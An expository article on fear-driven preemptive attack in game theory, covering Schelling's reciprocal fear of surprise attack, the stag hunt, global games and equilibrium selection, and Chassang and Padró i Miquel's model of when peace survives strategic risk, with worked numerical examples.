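# Fear-driven preemption and strategic risk in global-game models of conflict

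## The fear of being attacked first

Fear-driven preemption is an attack that one side launches because it believes the other is about to attack, not because it hopes to gain anything from war. Two governments, or two strangers with guns, may both prefer peace and still fight if each thinks that whoever moves second will fare worse. Economists and political scientists study the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of their work concerns strategic risk, which is uncertainty about what the other player will do. This uncertainty remains even when each side knows almost exactly what peace and war are worth to both. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel showed that, under strategic risk, more destructive weapons can make peace harder to keep.

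The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its modern form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder means to shoot, and shoot first. Or he may think the householder thinks that he means to shoot, and so on. Either man could kill the other and honestly call it self-defence. Schelling found the same structure in business partners who could each run off with the joint assets, and in a criminal gang under police pressure, whose members inform because they fear the others will kill them to stop them informing.

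Long before anyone modelled fear-driven attack mathematically, Thomas Hobbes argued in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power above them come to distrust one another, and that their most reasonable defence is then "anticipation", which means mastering others by force or guile before they become dangerous. He listed three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes men invade for gain; "diffidence" (distrust), for safety; and glory, for reputation. He added that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and that their presence obliges everyone else to invade too, since nobody could survive for long by only defending themselves. Modern theorists call this reasoning a fear spiral.

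Rousseau, in *A Lasting Peace*, applied the argument to states. He was explaining the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a European federation, and had to answer the objection that if peace suits everyone, it should come about without one. He replied that a ruler with no guarantee of peace is anxious to begin the war at a moment that suits him, before a neighbour does the same to him. He concluded that many offensive wars are "unjust precautions" by which the attacker protects what he already has.

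The political scientist Robert Jervis examines the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He points out that a private citizen can put bars on his windows and alarm nobody but burglars. Britain before the First World War, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also seize German colonies and trade. The dilemma becomes acute when attack is easier than defence, because a state can then protect itself only by threatening its neighbour or striking it. Jervis compares this to a policeman in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon.

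### A game with two equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Take two players, A and B. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stay peaceful or attack. Four payoffs describe everything that can happen to a player:

- Π = 80, the value of lasting peace, if neither attacks;
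- F = 60, for attacking first, while the other stays peaceful;
- W = 40, for attacking at the same time as the other;
- S = 30, for staying peaceful while the other attacks first.

Lasting peace is really a stream of benefits. If each period of peace is worth π, and a player values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one (the discount factor), the stream adds up to Π = π/(1 − δ). A π of 8 and a δ of 0.9 give 80. With A's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

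| | B stays peaceful | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays peaceful** | 80, 80 | 30, 60 |
| **A attacks** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

Striking first gives an advantage, since F exceeds W and W exceeds S. Greed is not a motive for attack, because even a perfectly successful surprise attack has a payoff 20 lower than peace.

A player's best response is the action that pays most, given what the other player does. If B stays peaceful, A gets 80 from peace and 60 from attacking, so peace is the best response. If B attacks, A gets 40 from attacking too and only 30 from sitting still, so the best response is to attack. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions each of which is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing course alone. This game has two such pairs, peace on both sides and war on both sides. Both players prefer the first, by 80 to 40. But the second is just as stable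 once they are in it, because a player who expects war and lays down arms alone drops from 40 to 30. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each player attacks at random with a certain probability, but it is precarious: the slightest extra suspicion tips both players into war.)

Which way a player goes depends on how likely an attack seems. Let p be the chance that the other attacks. Staying peaceful is worth 80(1 − p) + 30p on average, or 80 − 50p. Attacking is worth 60(1 − p) + 40p, or 60 − 20p. Attacking is better when 30p exceeds 20, that is, when p exceeds 2/3. In general the critical probability is

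(Π − F) / ((Π − F) + (W − S)).

Schelling gives an equivalent formula in terms of two losses. Π − F is the loss from attacking a player who would have stayed peaceful, and W − S is the loss from not attacking a player who was going to attack. Here the first loss is 20 and the second is 10, so a player strikes only if the odds of being attacked are better than two to one. In Schelling's own example, the payoffs are 1 for peace, h for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a simultaneous attack and −h for suffering a surprise attack, so the critical probability is 1 − h. If h is 0.5, a player strikes when the probability of being attacked is above one half, and if h is 0.9, when it is above one in ten.

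The formula also shows how vulnerability encourages attack. If S falls from 30 to 0 and everything else stays the same, the victim of a surprise attack loses everything, and the critical probability drops from 2/3 to 1/3, though neither side has become greedier. Jervis regards this fear of being exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma; small states that an enemy can overrun in a day have to be more suspicious than large ones that can absorb a blow. If S instead rises to 40, the same as W, the critical probability becomes 1, and no amount of suspicion makes it worth striking first. Schelling drew the corresponding lesson about nuclear forces from Old West gunfighters. A revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. Had each been certain of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained much by drawing first.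 On this view, a balance of terror is stable only if each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first.

### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Game theorists call the game above a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Hunters can catch a deer if every man keeps his post, but one of them chases a passing hare and the others lose the deer. Rousseau's hunter leaves because he hardly thinks ahead. In the modern version, the hunter would rather have venison but leaves because he doubts that the others will stay. Jervis lists reasons for that doubt. Another hunter may not understand the situation, may be unable to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or may himself suspect a third man. Voicing the suspicion gives the others a reason to leave too.

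Two other games look similar but work differently, and the difference depends on two quantities. The predatory incentive, F − Π, is a player's gain from attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is the gain from attacking an opponent who is about to attack.

| Game | Π | F | W | S | F − Π | W − S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 80 | 60 | 40 | 30 | −20 | +10 | both peaceful, or both attack |
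| Prisoner's dilemma | 80 | 90 | 40 | 30 | +10 | +10 | both attack |
| Chicken | 80 | 90 | 20 | 30 | +10 | −10 | one attacks, the other gives way |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by attacking whatever the other does, so trust does not prevent an attack. A player who was certain of the other's good intentions would gain even more by attacking. Both players end up with 40 when they could have had 80, and only a binding agreement or a long future together can change this outcome. Jervis notes that players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely face much the same problem as players in a stag hunt.

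Chicken arises when war is so destructive that it is the worst outcome. A player who expects an attack then prefers to yield, so a player wins by appearing unwilling to back down. Economists call attacks in this game strategic substitutes. In a stag hunt, a player who expects an attack becomes more inclined to attack, and the attacks are strategic complements. Frightening the opponent may therefore help in chicken, but in a stag hunt it brings on the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

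Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, build greed and fear directly into the payoffs. An aggressor pays a cost c, gains µ (greed) if the other side is peaceful, and avoids a loss of d (fear) if the other side is aggressive. The predatory incentive is then µ − c and the preemptive incentive d − c. A player with µ < c < d faces a stag hunt, in which the best response is to match the other side's choice. They find the same logic in Hobbes, who told people to seek peace as far as they have hope of it and otherwise to use all the advantages of war.

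Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, observe that some authors use "security dilemma" for games like the prisoner's dilemma and others for coordination games like the stag hunt. They reserve the term for coordination games. Jervis treated the security dilemma as a further difficulty that states face and stag hunters do not. The choice of label can mislead, because a government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will see no point in reassuring its rival, even though reassurance may be all that is needed.

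### Preemptive and preventive attack

People use "preemptive" and "preventive" almost interchangeably, but the motives differ. A preemptive attack forestalls one that the attacker thinks is imminent. A preventive attack starts a war now because the opponent will be stronger later. According to Levy's *Preventive War*, preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want a war soon because they fear a worse one later. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive because it aimed to stop a change in the balance of power, not an imminent attack.

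The two motives often appear together. Thucydides, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote on the origins of the Peloponnesian War, has the envoys of Corcyra urge Athens to move before its enemies do, while the Corinthians scold Sparta for waiting until Athens has grown stronger. Historians still disagree about how much each motive contributed to war in 1914. Jervis stresses a preemptive motive, the belief on both sides that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Levy argues that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise, yet insisted that Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame, which is hard to explain by fear of being second alone.

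The basic game can represent only preemption. Its payoffs stay the same over time, so neither side has reason to think it must fight now or fight at a disadvantage later. Only the preemptive incentive W − S can drive its players to war.

### Why would either side attack?

Both players prefer peace, and each knows that the other does too. War and peace are both equilibria, and it is not obvious why two sensible players would end up at war.

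Schelling looked for the answer in accidents and madness. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, because a commander panics or someone launches by mistake, and assumed that both players know both chances. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side of the basic game, a player who stays peaceful can expect a payoff of 70 and one who attacks can expect 56, so both stay peaceful by choice. Each can work out that the other will do the same, so worrying about the other's madness, or about the other's worry, gives neither a further reason to attack. The chance that at least one side attacks is 36 per cent, all of it from the original accidents. If one side's chance of irrational attack rises above 2/3, the other side attacks deliberately, and the first foresees this and attacks as well. Fear therefore either adds nothing to the risk or makes war certain. Schelling found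 the same result when the players moved in turn, with a small risk at every move.

To model fear that grows by degrees, Schelling had to change how the players decide. Two frightened men with guns may produce this kind of fear simply by making each other nervous. The more interesting case is a radar system, which can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, guarding against one error means accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it "retaliates". This makes a false alarm more likely, which usually gives the other government reason to demand less evidence too. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, and if the two are equally prone to deliberate attack and must have identical systems, they would do best with none at all. But an agreement to do this is difficult to police, because neither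 can see how long the other will wait to be sure. Schelling suggested that the richer side might even pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

The warning-system model explains how fear can multiply accidental wars, but not why a player would choose war on purpose when the known risks are low. For that case, Schelling assumed that two players who both see peace as the best outcome will choose it. He conceded that this assumption is questionable when peace is only a little better than a successful surprise attack, since one of them might then attack just to be safe.

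The basic game assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Schelling considered dropping this assumption and assigning a separate probability to every step of "he thinks I think". He gave up the idea because nothing in the problem determined the later probabilities from the earlier ones, and he doubted that special games in which they did would reveal much about the general case. Global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, are special games of this kind, and they often leave only one of the two equilibria.

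## How slight private uncertainty selects peace or war

Schelling abandoned the chain of "he thinks I think" because each link seemed to need a separate assumption. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) found a single assumption that determines every link. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player observes them with a small private error. A player who knows how large the errors usually are can work out what the other has probably seen, what the other probably thinks the first player has seen, and so on for any number of steps. With two players and two actions each, only one of the two equilibria remains as the errors shrink towards zero.

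### Common knowledge and risk dominance

The private errors remove common knowledge, in which each player knows a fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two generals who hear a figure read aloud in the same room have common knowledge of it. If each gets the figure from his own spy, both may be right and nearly certain, but neither can be sure what the other's spy reported. In *Global Games*, the standard survey, Morris and Shin (2000) trace multiple equilibria to two convenient assumptions: that the payoffs are common knowledge, and that in equilibrium each player is certain what the others will do. Together these assumptions allow the players' beliefs and actions to match perfectly, on either war or peace.

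John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between two equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). For each equilibrium, they multiply the losses that each player would suffer by abandoning it alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the basic game, a player loses 20 by abandoning peace alone and 10 by abandoning war alone, so peace is risk-dominant, with a product of 400 against 100. If S falls from 30 to 0, a player who abandons war alone loses 40, and war becomes risk-dominant, with 1,600 against 400, although both players still prefer peace.

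Risk dominance is simpler to test when the two players have the same payoffs. The risk-dominant action is then the one with the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other equally likely to choose either action. Peace therefore risk-dominates war when the critical probability is above one half, and in the basic game it is 2/3. For unequal players, Oyama's lecture notes *Global Games* (2024) add up the minimum probability each player must assign to the other playing its part in an equilibrium. The equilibrium is risk-dominant if the sum is below 1. In the basic game each player stays peaceful if it gives peace a chance of at least 1/3, so the sum for peace is 2/3. If S is 10 for player B alone, B needs a chance of at least 0.6, and the sum is 0.93, so peace is still narrowly risk-dominant.

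### Eliminating choices from both ends

To turn the basic game into a global game, let attacking carry an extra cost θ, which an attacker pays whatever the other player does. A negative θ is a gain, such as popularity at home. A player's payoffs are then:

| | The other stays peaceful | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | 80 | 30 |
| **Attack** | 60 − θ | 40 − θ |

The payoff from peace exceeds the payoff from attacking by 20 + θ against a peaceful opponent and by θ − 10 against an attacker. An action is dominant if it is better whatever the other player does, so attack is dominant when θ is below −20 and peace is dominant when θ is above 10. When θ is between these values, both peace and war would be equilibria if θ were common knowledge. The basic game is the case θ = 0.

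Now suppose that neither player sees θ exactly. Each receives a private signal x, which is θ plus an error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and beforehand every value of θ is equally likely. A player who sees x then has x as its best guess of θ. It also expects the other's signal to lie around x, with a standard deviation of √2σ, because two errors separate the signals. If p is the chance that the other attacks, peace is better by

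20 + x − 30p.

The derivation follows an investment example by Carlsson and van Damme that Morris and Shin work through in their survey. The game here is the same except for its units. We set σ = 5.

In round 1, a player who sees less than −20 attacks, because it expects to gain by attacking even if the other is certain to be peaceful. A player who sees more than 10 stays peaceful even if it is certain the other will attack.

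*Round 2.* Each player now knows that the other will attack after any signal below −20. Consider a player who sees −16 and assumes the best case, in which the other stays peaceful after every signal above −20. The chance that the other's signal is below −20 is about 29 per cent, so the gain from peace over attack is 4 − 8.6 = −4.6, and the player attacks. The same reasoning applies to every signal below −14.0. Similarly, a player who sees 6 does better to stay peaceful even in the worst case, in which the other attacks after every signal below 10, and so does anyone who sees more than 4.0.

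*Later rounds.* Each player knows that the other has reasoned this far, and the two limits close in on each other:

| Round | Attack below | Stay peaceful above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 10 |
| 2 | −14.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −10.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −8.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −7.2 | −2.8 |
| Limit | −5 | −5 |

The limits can meet only at a signal where a player is indifferent when the other uses that same signal as its cutoff. A player exactly at the cutoff gives even odds to the other's having seen a lower value, and so to being attacked. Peace is then better by 20 + x − 15, which is zero at x = −5. In the general notation, the cutoff is

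((F − Π) + (W − S)) / 2,

the average of the predatory incentive, −20, and the preemptive incentive, 10.

In the basic game, θ = 0 is above the cutoff, so the players keep the peace. At θ = −10 they fight and get 50 each, although peace would give them 80 each and would be an equilibrium if θ were common knowledge. Greater vulnerability raises the cutoff, so if S is 0, the cutoff is 10 and the basic game ends in war.

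### Why a tiny error is enough

The cutoff stays the same when the error is smaller. If σ is 0.5 instead of 5, the first step up from −20 covers only 1.2 instead of 6, because a player worries that the other has seen a signal below −20 only when its own signal is very close to −20. The elimination takes more rounds but reaches the same cutoff. At the cutoff, a player cares only whether the other's signal is lower than its own, and the probability of that is one half whatever the size of the error.

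Miscoordination does disappear as σ shrinks. When the true θ is 0 and σ is 5, each player has a 16 per cent chance of seeing a signal below −5 and attacking. When σ is 1, the chance is less than one in a million. The possibility of a mismatch still determines which equilibrium the players reach, even when mismatches almost never happen.

Many levels of mutual knowledge cannot replace common knowledge. Suppose σ is 0.18 and both players see −8. Each is more than 99 per cent sure that θ is above −14, more than 99 per cent sure that the other is 99 per cent sure of this, and so on through ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ is above −14, peace would be an equilibrium, but here both players attack because −8 is below the cutoff.

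Morris and Shin explain this with an idea from the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. In this global game, "θ is above a certain value" is never common p-belief for any p above one half, however small the error, because a player right at the edge always thinks the other is equally likely to be on either side of it. An equilibrium that needs more confidence than that cannot last. In the basic game, war needs each player to think an attack at least 2/3 likely, while peace needs each to think it only 1/3 likely that the other will hold back.

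Players can reach the equilibrium choice without thinking through all these levels. They can estimate θ, assume that the other player is equally likely to attack or not, and choose the better action. Morris and Shin show that this works even far from the cutoff, where the assumption of even odds is wrong. A player who sees 8 should think an attack very unlikely, but it would stay peaceful even if it assumed even odds. Experimenters have since tested such cutoffs in the laboratory.

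Carlsson and van Damme's theorem shows that a single outcome remains as the errors vanish, and that the form of the errors does not affect which outcome it is. Both results hold for any game with two players and two actions, even if the players' payoffs differ. For games with more players or actions, *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner, proves that a single outcome still remains if the actions are strategic complements, but finds that it may depend on details of the errors. The paper's counterexample has two players with four actions each. A government has four actions if, for example, it can do nothing, go on alert, mobilise or strike.

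### News that both sides see

In the derivation, all the players' information about θ is private. Suppose instead that both players also read the same published forecast of −5, whose error has a standard deviation of τ = 2, and that σ = 5. Each player's estimate then stays close to the forecast, and each knows that the other's does too. The game now has three equilibria, in which the players attack when their estimate is below −20, below −5 or below 10. Since almost every estimate is near −5, the first equilibrium almost always produces peace and the last almost always produces war.

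Morris and Shin give an exact condition for when several equilibria can return. In the basic game with σ = 5, the equilibrium is unique if τ is above about 6.8. With σ = 0.5, the limit is about 2.1, so a forecast four times as vague as the private signals can restore several equilibria. Uniqueness depends on σ being small relative to the square of τ, so private information that is merely more precise than public information does not guarantee it.

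Public news matters even when there is only one equilibrium. Let σ be 0.1, τ be 0.94 and the forecast be −6. The players practically ignore the forecast in estimating θ, since their own signals are so much better. But the cutoff moves from −5 to about 3, so a player whose nearly exact signal is 2 attacks. Such a player expects the forecast to have pulled the other's estimate down very slightly, and because the errors are tiny, a slight pull changes the odds a lot. At the new cutoff, it gives a chance of about three in four, rather than one half, to the other's being the more pessimistic. (Forecasts this accurate would almost never miss by so much, so players would seldom find themselves in this position.)

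The public signal can also come from the game itself. Morris and Shin (2007), in the slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among the main criticisms of the theory, because market prices publicly reveal what many traders privately know and so bring back multiple equilibria. *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* accepts this and studies a policymaker whose choices reveal information to the people who might attack a currency or a government. It finds probabilistic predictions that hold in every equilibrium. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, a guide from Germany's central bank, count disclosure rules among the measures that can steady a fragile financial system, since fragility depends on how information and beliefs are structured as well as on weak finances.

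Players might avoid the problems caused by private signals by telling each other what they have seen. Morris and Shin show that honest announcements can bring about the best outcome if a player who does not intend to cooperate gains nothing from the other's cooperation. That condition fails here, because an attacker gets 20 more if the other stays peaceful. A government about to attack would therefore like its rival to believe that θ is high, so its assurances cannot be fully credible. Some announcements may still convey part of the truth and lead to a better outcome than silence.

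### When peace is never the dominant choice

Elimination needs a starting point at each end. At the lower end, θ must be able to fall so far that a player would attack even a peaceful opponent out of greed, which is easy to imagine. At the upper end, attacking must be able to hurt the attacker so much that a player would rather absorb a first strike than attack at the same time. Many models of war exclude this second possibility. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, assume that W always exceeds S and make the value of peace the uncertain quantity, so attacking at every opportunity is always an equilibrium in their model.

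Suppose the basic game is played without θ, and Π varies instead, with each player observing it with a tiny private error. Attack is dominant when Π is below 60. Iterated elimination of dominated strategies extends the range in which players must attack up to 70, where Π − F equals W − S. Above 70 the players can keep the peace, but war remains possible because a player who is certain of being attacked still does better to attack. Private uncertainty can therefore make war inevitable, but not peace.

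*Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, Chassang's doctoral thesis (2007), studies the case in which neither action is ever dominant. If the errors in players' private signals are small enough, and each equilibrium is risk-dominant for some values of the uncertain quantity, there are exactly three equilibria: always cooperate, always defect, and cooperate only above a cutoff close to the risk-dominant cutoff. Only in the third do players respond to what they see. The thesis also proves that, as the errors shrink, the cutoffs approach the risk-dominant ones at a common rate across families of games. This matters when payoffs depend on future play, as the value of peace does in a long rivalry.

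The version of the theorem in Morris and Shin requires only that extreme values, at which one action is dominant, have some chance of occurring, however small. But experience can rule those values out. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models many people who can attack a regime of unknown strength in each period. The first period has one equilibrium. If the regime survives, everyone learns that it is not very weak and knows that the others have learned this too. Attacking is then never again dominant for anyone, so an equilibrium with no further attacks always exists. As people gather more private information, other equilibria can appear, with attacks at different times. The effect weakens if the regime's strength also changes in ways that nobody can observe, because people whose signals suggest a very weak regime may then find attack dominant again.

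### Other small doubts, other outcomes

The most general objection is that common knowledge can fail in many ways besides private errors in a signal. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, argue that other, equally slight failures can select the opposite outcome. They begin with Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game, which can be restated in the units used here.

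Suppose θ is either −32 or −8 with equal probability, and only player A learns which. If it is −8, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Then both players choose.

- If θ is −32, attack is dominant, so A attacks.
- If B receives nothing, it gives a probability of 2/3 to θ being −32, and attacks.
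- If A sends its message and hears nothing back, it knows that θ is −8, but it gives a probability of 2/3 to its message having gone missing and B being about to attack. At θ = −8, a player attacks if the chance of being attacked exceeds 0.4, so A attacks.

The same argument applies to B after one message, to A after one confirmation, and so on. Both players therefore attack no matter how many messages get through.

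Suppose 16, a value at which peace is dominant, replaces −32 and everything else stays the same. A player whose last message went unanswered now believes with probability 2/3 that the other is peaceful. The chance of an attack is at most 1/3, below 0.4, so everyone stays peaceful. After twenty messages, a player in either version knows that θ is −8, knows that the other knows, and so on through twenty levels, but it attacks only in the version with −32.

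Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is possible in general. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination of actions that no reasonable belief about the other players could justify. When there are finitely many possible states of belief, an arbitrarily small change in the players' beliefs, at every level up to any chosen number, can make any given rationalizable action the only one, and it remains the only one under further small changes. The theorem assumes, as Carlsson and van Damme do, that every action is dominant for some possible payoffs. An analyst who can observe only finitely many levels of belief can therefore predict only what is true of every rationalizable action, which rules out neither peace nor war in the middle range of the basic game. Their *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* extends the result to repeated games, where it covers any payoffs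 that the game can produce and that give each side at least what it can secure for itself.

One defence concerns what counts as a small change. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris count a change as small only if the original payoffs are almost certain before anyone receives any information. In the e-mail game, θ = −8 has only an even chance at that stage, so by this standard neither version is close to the game in which −8 is common knowledge. War is the risk-dominant outcome at −8, and Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that some games close to the original in Kajii and Morris's sense select war, but none selects peace. They reply that in many real situations the players simply have beliefs, and the stage before anyone learns anything is the modeller's invention. Two rival governments in a crisis seem closer to this description.

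Critics have questioned other assumptions of the theorem. Penta (2013) objects that the theorem drops all common knowledge about payoffs, which is too demanding in many settings, and studies what happens when some of it remains. If it is common knowledge that neither side would ever want to attack a peaceful neighbour, for example, doubts about greed cannot start a chain. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, consider players who suspect, perhaps only slightly, that someone will stop reasoning after finitely many steps. Several rationalizable actions can then survive small changes in beliefs. This weakens both Weinstein and Yildiz's claim that multiplicity is fragile and the elimination argument in global games, which needs more rounds of reasoning as the errors shrink.

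### Which beliefs drive the result

Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, set the signals aside and trace the unique outcome to rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponent's. They prove that a player has a single rationalizable action whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs, meaning that the players are nearly sure of them, nearly sure that the others are nearly sure, and so on. In a standard global game with vanishing errors, rank beliefs are one half, which explains the even odds at the cutoff.

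Rank beliefs also explain the cases that seemed to contradict the theory. After the gloomy forecast, a player at the cutoff thought there was about a three in four chance that the other was more pessimistic. In the e-mail game, each player thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the other has handled fewer messages. Having handled fewer messages puts a player nearer to a case where attack is dominant in one version, and nearer to a case where peace is dominant in the other. If both players in the basic game are known to give probability r to the other having the lower θ, the cutoff is where 20 + θ = 30r, which is −5 when r is 1/2, 0 when r is 2/3 and −10 when r is 1/3. Two governments that each think the other is more nervous will therefore fight at some costs of war that would have kept them at peace if each had thought the other as steady as itself.

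This also answers a complaint that Morris and Shin record in their 2007 slides, that debates about the relative precision of public and private signals mean little if nobody knows what those signals are in real life. *Common belief foundations of global games*, which they drafted that year, gives two conditions for a single equilibrium, neither of which is stated in terms of precision. Rank beliefs are also hard to measure, but one can at least ask a government whether it thinks its rival is more afraid than it is itself.

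*Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rank-belief condition still yields one outcome when there are so many players that no individual affects the total, even if the players do not start from the same probabilities. When they start from different probabilities, two sides can each believe that the other is usually the more frightened. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) studies players who see conditions only within a certain distance of themselves on a network. As that distance grows, each player's own information becomes arbitrarily precise, but whether the players can coordinate depends on whether their beliefs about one another's beliefs also become precise, which depends on the shape of the network.

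## When peace survives: the model of Chassang and Padró i Miquel

Rivals usually face each other for years, and an attacker mainly gives up continued peace. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore model a rivalry that goes on until someone attacks, and work out how much each period of peace must be worth for peace to last.

### The exit game

In each period, two neighbouring groups simultaneously choose whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, each receives π and the game moves on to the next period. If either attacks, the game ends and each group receives F, W or S, as in the basic game. Economists call this an exit game because an attack takes both groups out of it.

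The three final payoffs, F, W and S, each cover the whole war and everything after it. With δ = 0.9, an income of 1 per period forever is worth 10 today, so the basic game's F = 60, W = 40 and S = 30 are equivalent to incomes of 6, 4 and 3 per period, compared with 8 under peace.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) show in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* that the same payoffs arise in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma if both sides fight forever after the first attack. F is the one-period payoff from a surprise attack plus δW, and S is the victim's one-period payoff plus δW. Attacker and victim are in the same war from the second period on, so the preemptive incentive W − S comes entirely from the first period.

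### Peace under common knowledge

Suppose first that π never changes and that this is common knowledge. A group can attack now and get F, or wait one period and then attack, which gives π + δF. If π is 5, these options are worth 60 and 59, so the group attacks now. If π is 8, waiting one period is worth 62, and never attacking is worth 80. Waiting is better exactly when π exceeds (1 − δ)F, or equivalently when Π exceeds F.

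Peace can therefore last if, for both groups,

Π ≥ F.

In the example, the smallest π that allows peace is 6. The condition depends only on the predatory incentive, F − Π. W and S don't affect it because a group that is sure of its neighbour's next move never suffers a surprise attack. If S were −1,000, the minimum would still be 6.

### Peace under strategic risk

Chassang and Padró i Miquel then let the value of peace, x, vary from period to period, with each draw independent of the past. Each group observes x with a private error of at most σ in either direction. By the end of each period both have lived through it and know the true x. Private information therefore never carries over, and the future has the same value, V, at the start of every peaceful period.

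A group that stays peaceful beside a peaceful neighbour now gets x + δV. Put that sum in the place of Π, and each period becomes a one-shot global game like those in the previous section. As the errors shrink, the cutoff settles where staying peaceful gains as much against a peaceful neighbour as attacking gains against an attacker:

x + δV − F = W − S.

In the example, the cutoff is 70 − 0.9V. V depends in turn on the cutoff, since a future with frequent attacks is worth less. Suppose that x, the current value of peace, is almost always very close to 8. If both groups expect peace to last, V is 80 and the cutoff is −2. They would attack only if x fell below −2, which practically never happens, so their expectation would be correct. Now suppose that x is almost always close to 6.5. If both groups expected peace to last, V would be 65 and the cutoff 11.5. Since x is below this cutoff, both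 would attack immediately, and peace would not last.

The borderline is the π at which the cutoff equals π itself. Solving 70 − 0.9 × 10π = π gives π = 7. In general, peace between equal groups survives if

Π > F + W − S,

or, put differently, if the loss from attacking a peaceful neighbour, Π − F, is greater than the preemptive incentive, W − S. Strategic risk raises the smallest sufficient π by (1 − δ)(W − S), here from 6 to 7.

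| π | Π | Π − F | W − S | Cutoff if both expect lasting peace | Common knowledge | Strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | −10 | 10 | 25 | war | war |
| 6.5 | 65 | 5 | 10 | 11.5 | peace can last | war |
| 7.2 | 72 | 12 | 10 | 5.2 | peace can last | peace can last |
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 10 | −2 | peace can last | peace can last |

In the stag hunt with payoffs Π, F, W and S, peace can survive under common knowledge only if it is an equilibrium. Under strategic risk, it must also be the risk-dominant equilibrium.

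The result is exact only in the limit where the errors first shrink to zero and the distribution of x then narrows to the single value π. If the distribution narrowed first, π would be common knowledge and the minimum would drop back to 6. When the value of peace fluctuates, the groups need a little more than 7. For example, if x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its average has to be about 7.35, because the possibility of war in a bad year lowers V, and a lower V raises the cutoff.

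### Unequal groups

When the groups differ, each has its own critical probability. The group with the lower one, call it B, is quicker to strike and has a slightly higher cutoff. At its own cutoff, A therefore thinks an attack by B more likely than not, while B at its cutoff thinks an attack by A correspondingly less likely. As the errors vanish, the two chances add up to exactly 1. Peace survives if the two critical probabilities add up to more than 1, which rearranges to

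(Π − F_A)(Π − F_B) > (W_A − S_A)(W_B − S_B).

Each Π − F must also be positive, since otherwise two greedy groups would pass the test by multiplying one negative number by another.

Suppose only B becomes more vulnerable, and its S falls from 30 to −10. The left side is still 20 × 20 = 400, but the right side rises from 100 to 10 × 50 = 500, and peace fails. A's payoffs have not changed, but A attacks because B now has more to fear and is therefore more dangerous. Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe the two fears as compounding each other, which is why the condition multiplies them.

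### Losses that almost never happen

S matters even though surprise attacks on a peaceful group practically never occur. In the *Supplement to "Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation"* (2010), Chassang proves for a related class of exit games that the two players' cutoffs lie less than 2σ apart once the errors are small. One player can therefore catch the other unprepared only if x falls into a narrow band around the cutoffs, and this band shrinks with σ.

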